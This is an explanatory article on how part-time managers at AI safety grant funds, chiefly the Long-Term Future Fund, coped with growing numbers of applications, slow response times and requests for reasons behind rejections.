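# Evaluator capacity, response times and feedback to applicants at volunteer-run AI safety funds

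## How volunteer-run AI safety funds worked up to 2020

AI safety funds collect donations and grant them to people working to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the grants are small and may cover, for example, a year's living costs for a researcher working alone or the first budget of a new organisation. At some funds, people with other jobs choose the grants, reading applications for a few hours a week. How much they can read, and how quickly, largely determines how long applicants wait for an answer and whether they get an explanation.

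The main example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Its official purpose was wider than AI. In its public question session of December 2020, the people running it said they aimed to address global catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics. But a donor who sorted the fund's past grants for that session found that over half the money had gone to AI, about 19 times as much as had gone to pandemics.

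Three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its November 2020 round show the scale of its funding. Lee Sharkey received $44,668 to spend the year before his doctorate looking for ways to monitor the internal processes of AI systems while they run. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The smallest grant, $3,579, went to Maximilian Negele to study how long institutions such as universities and religious orders survive.

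### The funds and their hosts

The LTFF was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) built in early 2017. CEA is a charity at the centre of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. CEA (2018) explained that a small number of experts would choose the grants, so that donors would not each have to repeat the same research. EA Funds began to operate separately from CEA at the end of 2020 and rejoined it in mid-2025, according to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026).

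The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund on the same platform, supports projects that build up the effective altruism community. It was first called the EA Community Fund, became the EA Meta Fund in 2018 and took its present name later. It shared staff and procedures with the LTFF, so its record is relevant to the same questions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is separate from EA Funds, started in 2019 and advises a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its evaluators, called recommenders, state how much they value additional funding for each project, and software uses their answers to divide the budget.

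Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, was far larger than any of these funds and employed full-time grantmakers. Its size helps explain why the small funds existed. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, said in the December 2020 session that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors also disliked giving to individuals or very young organisations, because such gifts were often not tax-deductible. CEA was legally set up to make them deductible. Habryka thought that without the LTFF there would be a large gap in funding for starting projects. He also thought the fund's quick way of evaluating people suited only small grants, and he did not believe it could judge a new organisation well enough to justify giving it $500,000 every year.

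### What "volunteer-run" means

At EA Funds, a fund manager is a person who evaluates applications and votes on them. In 2020 the LTFF had five, whom it called volunteers. Neither they nor CEA took any payment from the funds, according to EA Funds' *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism*, and CEA covered the running costs from its own budget. When the platform appointed new teams the following spring, Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere thanked the earlier managers for working "entirely on a volunteer basis" (*EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, 2021).

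Managers were unpaid until March 2021, when they gained the option of charging $40 an hour as contractors. They still fitted the work around other jobs. In October 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's advertisement for a full-time chair still described the fund as "relying entirely on part-time fund managers" and listed lower reliability among the disadvantages. "Volunteer-run" loosely describes both the unpaid and the hourly arrangements.

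EA Funds had very few paid staff. Vollmer headed it in 2020, and CEA's operations staff handled payments and checks. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the platform then had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

The managers' other jobs were demanding. Of the three permanent LTFF managers in March 2021, Bergal was a researcher who had just accepted a post at Open Philanthropy, Adam Gleave was writing a doctorate on AI at Berkeley, and Habryka ran the discussion site LessWrong. The managers were busy partly because of the kind of people the fund wanted. Vollmer and Deere found that more experienced candidates typically had less time to offer, so each time the fund recruited, it had to weigh candidates' judgement against the hours they could give.

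In the Long-Term Future Fund's first question session, in 2018, Habryka said he had spent about 12 hours on the committee's first round of applications and around two hours a week since. He expected to settle at three or four hours a week, with peaks of 15 about four times a year, and he expected his colleagues to do less. A reader of the session estimated that five managers working 150 hours a year each, with their time valued at $300 an hour, donated labour worth $225,000 a year, perhaps a quarter of what the fund was giving away. The hourly rate is the reader's assumption, but the donated labour was a sizeable subsidy at any plausible rate.

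### From one manager to a committee

The LTFF began with a single manager, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy who ran both it and the EA Community Fund on the side. In a statement that CEA published in August 2018, he explained that he had planned to use the two funds for grants he wanted to make but could not through his employer, and had thought this would take little extra time. Few such grants turned up, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in these areas grew faster than he had expected.

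By April 2018 the LTFF had made one grant, of about $14,000, and still held $348,167, or 95 percent of everything donors had given it. By July the balance had passed $1 million, after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. Donors complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, that the money sat in cash, earning no interest, with no timetable for spending it. Charities in a 2017 survey had valued a donation received a year later at 12 percent less than one received immediately, so delay reduced the money's value. Some critics wanted donors to stop giving until the funds had a plan or more managers.

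In April, Beckstead told donors that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals from small new projects, the kind of applicants the LTFF later served, because he lacked the time to vet them properly and thought that badly vetted projects could do harm. He expected to make grants about once a year.

In August, CEA acknowledged that it had moved staff away from EA Funds earlier in the year and said it regretted having said so little about it. Beckstead made his last grants in July and stepped down. He wanted successors who could not make most of their grants elsewhere, because they would have more reason to give the funds their attention.

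In October 2018, CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* handed the LTFF to a committee chaired by Matt Fallshaw, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Vollmer. CEA expected a team to put more total effort into each grant, draw on more personal networks, publish fuller explanations and train more people in grantmaking. It thought the largest risk was that teams would fail to agree. The platform's fund for global development kept its sole manager, as "something of a control group". In August, CEA had still held that managers should give when they saw good opportunities rather than on a schedule, but in October it put most of the funds on a fixed schedule of three rounds a year, in November, February and June.

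The new committee was short of time from the start. It paid out $95,500 in November 2018 and left part of the available money unspent. Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) explained in *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* that they had rushed to finish before the Christmas giving season and lacked time to sufficiently evaluate many applications that looked promising. Fallshaw attributed this to the committee being new, and the next round partly supports him. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the committee reopened applications for two weeks and recommended $875,150 for 21 recipients (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*). Unspent money was no longer the main complaint. Wage succeeded Fallshaw as chair that summer.

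### How the committee decided on an application

An application went through assignment, evaluation, a vote, a review by the chair, a look by advisers and a legal check before the applicant heard anything.

The fund chair assigned each application to one manager. In the early years, this task was most of what distinguished the chair from the other managers, and Bergal remembered the chair as "a slightly special fund manager". The assigned manager read the proposal in detail and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. The manager then looked at the applicant's earlier work and consulted referees and, where the subject was unfamiliar, outside experts. Finally, the manager wrote a short assessment and proposed a score.

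Managers relied heavily on references to judge technical work. Habryka wrote in the November 2020 report that he did not fully understand Kosoy's research programme and had gone mainly by other researchers' strongly positive opinions of it. Bergal sent Sharkey's proposal to several AI safety researchers before backing it. One manager guessed in 2019 that properly vetting an applicant they didn't know took at least five hours beyond reading the application, and often ten.

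The other managers then voted by scoring the proposal from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and the fund compared the average with a threshold of about 2.5. Averaging meant that one enthusiastic manager could get a grant approved that a majority would have turned down. For example, if one manager scored a proposal at 5 and the other four scored it at 2, the average was 2.6 and the grant was approved. In the December 2020 session, Vollmer thought this was close to the best available mechanism and wondered whether the threshold should be even lower. The method has lasted. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same one at a related fund for AI risk, with the same scale and a threshold of between 2.5 and 3.

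The chair then reviewed the evaluation, and advisers could raise objections. In 2020 the advisers were Beckstead and Nicole Ross. For unusual cases, the managers consulted people outside the fund. When a doctoral student asked for an anonymous grant of up to $40,000, the managers had Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no tie to the fund, check their reasoning because donors could not check it themselves.

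The committee could only recommend grants. CEA held the money, and its staff had to confirm that each grant fitted the charity's legal purposes, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) warned applicants. In the early rounds, CEA refused only one recommendation outright. Private donors funded two others while CEA was still reviewing them, one because the money was needed urgently. After the legal check, the chair sent the applicant the decision.

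The response time, the number of days from application to decision, includes a good deal of waiting as well as evaluation. An application could wait for a manager to pick it up, for a referee to reply, for four colleagues to vote or for a lawyer, and most of these people had other commitments.

### The fund in 2020

When Bergal joined in June 2020, the LTFF had five managers and ran three funding rounds a year. In each round, the managers judged together all the applications that had arrived by the deadline. According to Bergal, a round usually drew around 50 applications, and the fund spent about $450,000 per round on average. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, a success rate of roughly one in six. The grants totaled about $1.3 million, an average of a little under $40,000 each.

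The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications over three rounds, well above the 150 that 50 per round would give, because November brought three times as many as the round before. If the two earlier rounds were equal in size, they brought about 42 applications each and November about 127. The number of good applications, judged by the managers' average scores, only doubled. The fund attributed the increase to better outreach, especially through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

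Five managers who each worked three or four hours a week would have had roughly 260 to 350 hours between rounds. With 50 applications, that allowed five to seven hours for each, about the least that a stranger's proposal was thought to need. With 127, it allowed only two to three. These estimates are generous because Habryka expected those weekly hours only of himself, not of all five managers.

Application rounds at least made the work predictable. Managers with other jobs could set aside time for one busy period and then leave the fund alone for a while. They lost this advantage in 2021, when the LTFF began accepting applications at any time.

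The managers knew they were short-staffed. Gleave said in the December 2020 session that he would gladly have added some people, but that each new member made the committee harder to coordinate. Vollmer was considering adding one or more full-time staff to work alongside the part-time committee. Vollmer and Deere reported that managers' time had limited all three of the platform's committee-run funds in November 2020, and that the March 2021 round again broke the record for applications.

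## 2021 to 2023: applications outgrow the managers' hours

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 129 applications in its March 2021 round. The managers desk-rejected 33, refusing them quickly without a full evaluation. The fund told donors that the managers were evaluating the other 96 and would probably fund 20 to 30 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Three months later, the fund stopped using rounds and began accepting applications all year.

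### The move to rolling applications

Under the old timetable, EA Funds set three deadlines a year and planned to announce decisions 26 days after each. Anyone who missed the deadline of 7 March 2021 had to wait until 13 June to apply and until 9 July for an answer. Someone ready to apply on a random day would have waited, on average, about two months for the next deadline and about twelve weeks in total for a decision, unless the case was urgent enough for the managers to consider between rounds.

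In June 2021, Vollmer announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021) that the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund would accept applications at any time. The two funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42, and to answer urgent ones within a few days where they could. Payment would follow one to six weeks after the decision. The platform's Animal Welfare Fund continued to take applications in rounds.

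Bergal had become chair that February and pushed for the change, crediting the idea to Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she guessed that it had raised the fund's impact considerably by bringing in good projects that funders with fixed rounds or narrower interests would never have seen. In reply to Vollmer's announcement, Josh Jacobson, an LTFF grantee, wrote that he knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they thought less valuable.

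Managers had previously worked to one deadline for all the applications in a round. Now each application had its own, 21 or 42 days after it arrived, and an applicant who had to respond to a job or university offer might ask for an earlier one. A fund that receives 90 applications a month takes on about three new deadlines a day. To meet them, its managers have to work steady hours, which is what people with demanding jobs elsewhere find hardest.

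EA Funds had also recently lowered its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000, and Vollmer's announcement listed student scholarships, career exploration and local groups among the things the funds would support. Small grants probably added more to the managers' work than to the fund's spending, because someone still had to read each request.

### How fast applications grew

The LTFF received fewer than 18 applications a month in 2020, 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. The rate then fell to 75 a month, based on the 825 applications that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted over the 11 months covered by *May 2023 to March 2024*.

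| Period | Applications a month | Multiple of the 2020 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1 |
| Second half of 2021 | 35 | 2 |
| 2022 | 69 | 3.9 |
| Early 2023 | 90 | 5.1 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 4.3 |

Grants grew even faster than applications. The fund made 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 34 grants in 2020. Its success rate almost doubled, to 30 percent, and its annual grantmaking rose sevenfold, to $9.1 million. Approving an application generally takes more work than refusing it, because somebody has to settle the budget and take the grant through legal checks, so the managers' workload probably grew faster than the number of applications.

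Some of the new demand came from training programmes. Many participants in SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI alignment with experienced researchers, applied for money to continue the research they began there. The fund found their applications better than usual and highly time-sensitive.

The managers' hours did not grow with the number of applications. Bergal estimated that each manager worked 3 to 10 hours a week and thought the hours had been falling recently. She said the fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, but that in practice they worked less.

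### Bergal's diagnosis

Bergal published her reflections in August 2023, when she announced that she would step down as chair. She thought the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, and she accepted a fair share of the blame because she was the person most responsible for running it and for the increase in applications. Her criticism was mostly about applicants' experience, and she had no particular reason to think that the quality of the fund's grants had declined.

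She traced the trouble first to the part-time arrangement. No manager had a boss at the fund, so nobody could insist on regular hours or hold a colleague to a deadline. She thought even very conscientious people struggle with two sets of duties under those conditions, and she named herself as the main example.

The managers also changed often, usually because they wanted to put their other work first. Wage and Toner left after Bergal joined, and Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan had also left by 2023. Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, joined and stayed, and a series of guest managers served for limited periods. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to its evaluator's time at the fund. When an experienced manager left, the fund therefore lost that person's hours, and Bergal, as chair, had to spend more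 of her own time checking the replacement's work.

In 2020 all the managers had scored each proposal, but by 2023 one manager normally judged it and Bergal looked it over. Zhang said that September that two or three people usually rated an application, which is consistent if he was counting the chair. Daniel Eth, another manager, said that large or borderline grants drew more votes. Using one evaluator saved many hours of reading but ended most of the discussion among managers. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and thought it had made the work less enjoyable.

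The managers saved time partly because the chair took on more work. Bergal assigned every application, tracked its deadline and served as the second reader, all alongside her job at Open Philanthropy. If these tasks took her only 15 minutes per application, 90 applications a month would have filled more than five hours a week, all the time the fund asked of an ordinary manager, before she had evaluated anything herself. Zhang thought some of the fund's past dysfunction came from Bergal's uncertainty about whether the LTFF or her main job was the better use of her time.

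Bergal stopped requiring the detailed reports that the fund had published to explain its grants to donors, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A database of grants replaced the reports. She had hoped that individual managers would keep writing explanations voluntarily, but admitted that this was never likely to happen without her active encouragement.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened that year and tried to give away a lot of money quickly, often to the kinds of people who also applied to the LTFF. Its closure sent more applicants to the LTFF and made each decision harder, because less money was available overall and another funder was less likely to correct a mistaken refusal. The LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it will make a grant, so that 28 percent of its earlier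 grants from 2022 would have fallen short. Eth observed that borderline cases now took more deliberation. The fund also lost a manager. Kagan sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and left the LTFF because of the work the collapse created there. Bergal thought the fund had been markedly less reliable in the eight months since.

### Response times

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. Bergal also gave a mean of 54 days, calculated over the fund's whole history, and warned that it was very unstable.

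A mean far above the median indicates that a minority of applicants waited a very long time. For example, if nine applicants in ten wait 30 days on average, the tenth must wait 270 days to bring the mean to 54. Closing a handful of such cases can shift the mean by days, which would explain the instability Bergal mentioned. But the two figures cover different periods, so part of the gap may come from changes over time.

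Desk rejections probably made the 29-day median response time shorter than the wait most serious applicants had. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the fund's success rate as 50 percent without desk rejections and 37.4 percent with them, so the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of all applications. If the median covers all applications and every desk rejection went out in less than 29 days, then 50 of every 100 applications would have had an answer by day 29, and about 25 of those would have been desk rejections. Only about 25 of the 75 fully evaluated applications would have had an answer by then, so about two-thirds of the applicants with a real chance of a grant would have waited longer than the median.

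Esben Kran, a reader who had noticed the same gap, asked the fund for the full distribution of response times and separate figures on successful applications. He asked again in September but did not get them.

In 2021 the fund had aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. It missed both targets, with a median wait of 29 days and an average of 54. Applicants in 2022 still got an answer sooner, on average, than applicants under the old rounds, who first had to wait for a deadline but knew the decision date in advance.

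### Two sums on capacity

At 90 applications a month, or almost three a day, and an average wait of 54 days, the fund would have had about 160 applications open at any time, or about 27 for each of its six managers. This estimate assumes a steady state, in which the number of open applications equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. With an average wait of 21 days, about 62 would have been open.

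The estimate assumes that the long-run mean of 54 days also held in early 2023 and that the fund was closing applications as fast as they came in. If it was falling behind, the true number was higher, because a mean of finished cases leaves out the applications still waiting. Even a small shortfall adds up quickly, since managers who can decide 80 applications a month when 90 arrive will have 60 more in the backlog after six months.

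Habryka estimated in the fund's question session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of around 1.5 full-time employees. At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, that is 3,120 hours a year. Ninety applications a month is 1,080 a year, which leaves 2.9 hours for each, or less after allowing for holidays. That time had to cover everything, including assigning the application, voting, writing to the applicant and chasing referees.

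If desk rejections had taken no time, the managers could have spent 3.9 hours on each of the other three-quarters of applications, still less than the five to ten hours that one manager had thought a stranger's application needed. Spending five hours on each of the roughly 810 applications that survived desk rejection would have required about two full-time people, and spending ten hours would have required about four. The lower estimate may be more accurate, because applicants whom the managers already knew needed less vetting.

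Habryka's figure of 1.5 FTE may also be too high. Six people signed the fund's report on the period to April 2023. If each worked 3 to 10 hours a week, their combined total was 18 to 60 hours, and only the top of that range amounts to 1.5 FTE. Guest managers may have made up some of the difference, as may Parikh, who worked full-time for EA Funds but looked after several funds. On either figure, the LTFF was short by between half a person and a few people, a small gap for an organisation giving away $9 million a year.

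### Grants on hold

In the summer of 2023 the LTFF also ran short of money. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 percent of its funding in 2022. After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted the LTFF to be more independent, and in August EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to it. For the next six months Open Philanthropy would instead give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. Bergal also left as chair because of this change, since EA Funds no longer wanted Open Philanthropy staff to lead its funds.

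EA Funds expected donors to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month, which the matching would raise to $360,000, but the managers thought they could find good uses for $1 million a month. In early July the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, EA Funds asked donors to help close the gap.

While it waited for donations, the fund put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that had passed its funding bar, starting with the lowest-rated, so those applicants got neither money nor a refusal. Zhang said that holding these grants and trying to refer them to other funders lengthened the waits. The shortage also took up his time, because he was putting fundraising ahead of answering applicants quickly. Some of the delay in 2023 therefore came from a lack of money, and more evaluators would not have removed it.

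The fund had not told everyone affected by the hold. When it disclosed the hold on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that an applicant he had just spoken to knew nothing about it. Another person had applied at the end of April, had emailed the fund twice in four months without an answer, and could not tell what the hold meant for the application. A manager apologised for missing the emails and said the fund should have just sent an explanation. The shortage of evaluators is a weaker excuse for this silence than for slow decisions, because a standard message to everyone on hold would have taken very little time.

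Applicants also saw conflicting statements about how long they would wait. Bergal had changed the application form to warn that the fund was low on capacity and might miss an applicant's deadline, and to advise people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too. But in September EA Funds still promised on its site that the LTFF would answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. The fund's average wait was 54 days, only two days short of eight weeks. If no one had waited more than eight weeks, nearly everyone would have had to wait almost that long, and the median shows that they did not. Many applicants must therefore have waited more than eight weeks.

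### The dispute of September 2023

These failures came up in the fund's September question session, when Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had written critically about several funders, asked how long the delays were. Zhang answered that the median was about a month and the average about two, which he called "obviously very bad". He hoped that new guest managers, better procedures and more certain funding would let the LTFF do somewhat better.

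Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, thought "somewhat better" was far too modest. He pointed out that the average presumably included many easy decisions and that the fund was breaking its own eight-week promise. As he understood it, applicants whose date had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to learn what was happening. He wanted the fund to publish its actual response times. He suggested that a fund that could not manage the basics might not be the alternative to Open Philanthropy that donors should look for.

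Zhang called this criticism very fair, but Parikh disagreed. Although he accepted that the fund was slow and had set false expectations, he doubted that Carey could know it was slower than the average funder. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, another adviser to large donors. In 16 months the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million, with mostly part-time managers and very low overheads.

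Abraham Rowe, who had raised money from conventional foundations, supported him. Rowe guessed that a two-month answer was faster than about 80 percent of institutional funders, that a one-month answer was faster than 95 percent, and that the usual wait was three to six months. He also thought EA Funds had the fastest average response of the funders Parikh had listed. These were his impressions, and nobody in the exchange had response times for the other funders. Foundations mostly deal with organisations, which can often carry on while they wait. A two-month wait could matter more to LTFF applicants, many of whom were individuals who needed the answer to know whether they could afford to do the work at all.

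Habryka defended the fund by saying that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years, and that the fund would have been doing very well without that growth. The monthly figures only partly support him. Applications grew about two and a half times between late 2021 and early 2023, and fivefold only if measured from 2020. Grants rose more steeply, almost eightfold from 2020 to the year ending in March 2023.

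Carey conceded that a temporary fivefold increase could badly disrupt a fund. Another commenter, posting as Rebecca, did not think eight months to two years counted as temporary. She argued that the managers should at some point have seen that demand had changed and adapted their systems. She also doubted that demand would fall back to its old level, given the growing interest in AI safety. From May 2023 to March 2024, applications arrived on average at more than four times the 2020 rate, which supports her view.

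When Rebecca suggested automatic deadline reminders, Zhang replied that the fund already had them. In his experience, once a manager had missed one deadline, the next was easier to ignore, and the habit spread through the group. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines. His account suggests that more hours would have only partly solved the problem, because the managers knew which applications were late but nobody was responsible for making sure they were dealt with.

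Funders with salaried staff can also fall behind when they have too many applications for too few people. Habryka guessed that the Open Philanthropy team closest to the LTFF's work made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is about 50 grants per person, compared with roughly 170 per full-time equivalent at the LTFF. These figures are rough, and Zhang thought Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger, so each one presumably deserved more scrutiny. But Habryka had also heard from Open Philanthropy's grantees that it was slow to answer them. If the LTFF's applicants went there instead, he expected most of them to wait many months or be told that nobody had time to evaluate their request. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that many of its grantmakers were extremely short of time and that only one person worked full-time on grants for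 technical AI safety.

Zhang and Parikh never decided whether to judge the fund against its peers or against what its own managers thought they should achieve. Parikh's comparison counters the charge that the LTFF was unusually slow, but not Carey's complaint about the eight weeks, because the fund had chosen that figure and could have changed it in minutes. The two sides largely agreed on that point, though Zhang and Parikh thought more accurate expectations would have increased the fund's impact by at most 10 percent.

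### The remedies

The obvious solution was to add managers, but the fund struggled to find them, especially people with expertise in technical AI alignment. Bergal admitted that she was a poor recruiter because she was not convinced that people doing good research should take on a second role. She had also become less willing to lower the hiring standard, because she felt she had to read an entire application herself when she did not fully trust a manager's summary of it. A weaker recruit could therefore add to her work as chair and slow everyone down.

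Kagan favoured hiring people with more time and less expertise, partly because she thought hurried managers leaned too heavily on their personal networks. Giving What We Can, a donor-advice charity, still judged the fund's basic selection process to be good in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). A reader from SoGive, a charity research group, described a grants programme in which junior staff did much of the evaluation and senior staff stepped in at key moments. The senior staff rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior colleague was inclined to reject. Parikh replied that SoGive had handled 26 applicants, while the LTFF had about 1,000 a year, and he doubted the method would scale. But he was interested in creating junior posts, and he thought the EA Infrastructure Fund's experiment with assistant fund managers had gone well.

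Another possibility was regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants they choose. Bergal thought this might be easier to sustain. Regranters pick projects that interest them and work when it suits them, while LTFF managers have to work through whatever arrives. Gleave had left the LTFF but was regranting for Manifund, a new platform. Zhang believed Manifund's founders had started it largely because the LTFF was slow. But regranters would probably miss many of the good projects that came in through the LTFF's open form, and Bergal considered access to those projects one of the fund's main strengths.

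Returning to rounds would have required no new staff. Bergal said in September that the fund should do so if it did not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months, though the decision would not be hers. Rounds would have given the managers predictable busy periods again and applicants a known decision date, but they would not have given the managers more time. At 90 applications a month, a round every four months would have brought in 360, and the managers would still have had less than three hours on average for each unless the deadlines discouraged people from applying.

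Bergal also hoped that other funders would take over some of the LTFF's work, but Zhang had grown sceptical that they would. Since he started there in early 2022, people had been talking about closing the LTFF in favour of a programme at a larger organisation, yet the workload had only increased. Partly for this reason, he had begun to spend about 95 percent of his working time on EA Funds, at least temporarily.

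### The search for a full-time chair

In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised for a chair, offering a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 and a three-month trial that would lead to a permanent offer if successful. It strongly preferred someone full-time but would consider a person working 20 hours a week, provided the fund was their main job. It planned to offer interviews and paid trial tasks to about 30 candidates. In the advertisement, the fund reported a median response time of 28 days, with a long tail of much slower replies, and acknowledged that the delays caused applicants unnecessary stress.

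The advertisement describes a sample working day for the chair, who spends 40 minutes evaluating an urgent application because its assigned manager is on holiday, and an hour voting on others. The chair spends the rest of the day revising procedures, running a meeting, answering messages, handling a complaint about a grantee and talking to a donor. Such a chair would have added only modestly to the hours available for evaluation, but would have helped more by being at work every day to notice stalled applications and move them along.

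The fund accepted applications until 17 November and had evaluated a first batch by 21 November, but the search does not appear to have produced a new full-time chair. In their report on the period to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed the fund chair as Parikh, who was already running EA Funds as a whole. In December 2025, Carey asked under the Long-Term Future Fund's old advertisement whether the fund had decided against hiring anyone, and he had received no reply there by August 2026. The fund closed that month with its managers still working part-time. Parikh defended this arrangement in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, saying it relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they funded. Only the successor fund that EA Funds launched had a full-time team.

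## From 2022: rejection without reasons

Most applicants whom the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rejected never learned why. This was partly because its managers were short of time, but funders with salaried staff also rejected people without giving reasons. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, set off a long argument about the practice in 2022.

### The Future Fund's open call

The Future Fund hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. It held an open call, judged most applications within about two weeks and turned down more than 1,600. When applicants asked for reasons, a staff member replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that giving detailed feedback on that scale would have significantly reduced the fund's output for the year.

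A reader suggested hiring someone to follow the decisions and write them up. The staff member answered that early hires shape an organisation for a long time, and that the existing team would still have to check the new person's letters. An angry applicant might also post a badly worded letter on Twitter or threaten to sue. This risk grows with the number of letters. If each letter had a one in a thousand chance of causing a public row, 1,600 letters would have about an 80 percent chance of causing at least one.

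A fund can judge thousands of applications well in a fortnight and still be unable to say anything constructive about them, although the same reader doubted this. An organiser of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, has explained from experience how this happens. If a programme admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, the evaluator has to work out where an application falls short, and telling the applicant takes little more effort. When many people compete for a few places, the evaluator skims for the best, and most of the others fail simply because they did not stand out. A funder can choose good projects this way without forming a clear reason for refusing the rest. If the Future Fund worked like this, many of the 1,600 got very little attention, and the reader thought applicants would want to know even that.

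A defender of the fund guessed that proper feedback might reduce each applicant's chance of a grant by 30 or 50 percent, because the staff would get through fewer applications. He would rather have a 20 percent chance without feedback than a 10 percent chance with it. Another commenter, Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, thought he was exaggerating. The defender was counting the work of writing long letters and continuing to correspond with applicants, while several critics had asked only for a reason chosen from a prepared list. He conceded that this would probably be fine.

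TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers for employers, had already used this method. Its interviewers ticked boxes during the interview, for example if a candidate used a debugger poorly, and the candidate then received an email assembled from prewritten passages. Someone who had worked on the system estimated that it took an extra 30 seconds per candidate and said that fears of lawsuits and bad publicity had turned out to be greatly exaggerated. TripleByte had an easier task than a grantmaker because it tested candidates on a known set of skills.

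The Future Fund's staff member was interested in TripleByte's model and could imagine offering applicants who narrowly missed funding something similar. The plan was to reconsider at the next open call, but the fund closed when FTX collapsed that November.

### Zhang's case against detailed feedback

Linchuan Zhang, then a guest manager at the LTFF, argued the same year that giving detailed feedback was rarely worth a grantmaker's time. He held this view even though he enjoyed giving feedback and had earlier urged employers in effective altruism to give it to candidates they almost hired.

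Zhang believed that some grants do far more good than others. One grantmaker he quoted thought that the best tenth of her grants achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth. If so, a manager with a few hours a week should use them to find excellent projects, fund them quickly and help them succeed. Zhang argued that a quick note to rejected applicants seldom improves their plans. Improving them takes close attention and several calls, and even then a rejected project rarely becomes an outstanding one. A quick note can also do harm, because applicants may give a funder's opinion too much weight.

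He added that most applications the managers seriously consider fail because of doubts about the applicant or their fit with the project. Someone who writes a poorly planned research proposal might make an excellent operations manager, but grantmakers can't tell this from the application, and they are not career advisers.

Zhang's argument against detailed feedback is persuasive if the main benefit of such feedback is the chance of turning a rejected project into an outstanding one. But he gave little weight to the time applicants spend rewriting proposals that have no chance of success. He also gave much less reason to withhold a single sentence of feedback.

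In 2023 he said he would love the LTFF to give more feedback if it had about three times its current capacity. At its existing size, he thought the fund had more important things to do, including finding a new chair, making decisions faster and having more people read each application. He had once written a fairly elaborate explanation for an applicant, but someone talked him out of sending it, and he later thought they probably had good reasons.

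The fund had once offered more feedback. While it still worked in rounds, one manager promised to write individually to about seven rejected applicants who seemed especially likely to benefit. Later, another manager told a forum reader that the fund offered one-off feedback on applications. The reader was surprised, having understood from the fund's rejection email that it was receiving too many applications to provide any. The manager admitted the mistake. Requests for feedback had overwhelmed the fund, so it now gave feedback only when a manager actively wanted to. Whether applicants got an explanation therefore depended partly on who had read their application.

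### Telling the applicant and telling the public

In 2023, Zhang described a number of disguised cases from his work at the fund and gave further arguments against publishing the reasons for a rejection. Some of these arguments do not apply to giving the applicant the reasons privately.

The managers often relied on confidential information. In one case, another funder had told Zhang of serious problems with a project leader's competence. In another, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and after making his own enquiries, Zhang was unwilling to recommend a grant. Explaining these decisions, even privately, could expose an informant. But Zhang thought the most common reason on his list was that the fund had supported the person before and found the results mediocre. The applicant already knows about the earlier grant, so a manager can privately give this reason without exposing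 an informant. When a scientist told Zhang that a supposedly new line of research was common in its field, he could also have passed this on without naming the scientist.

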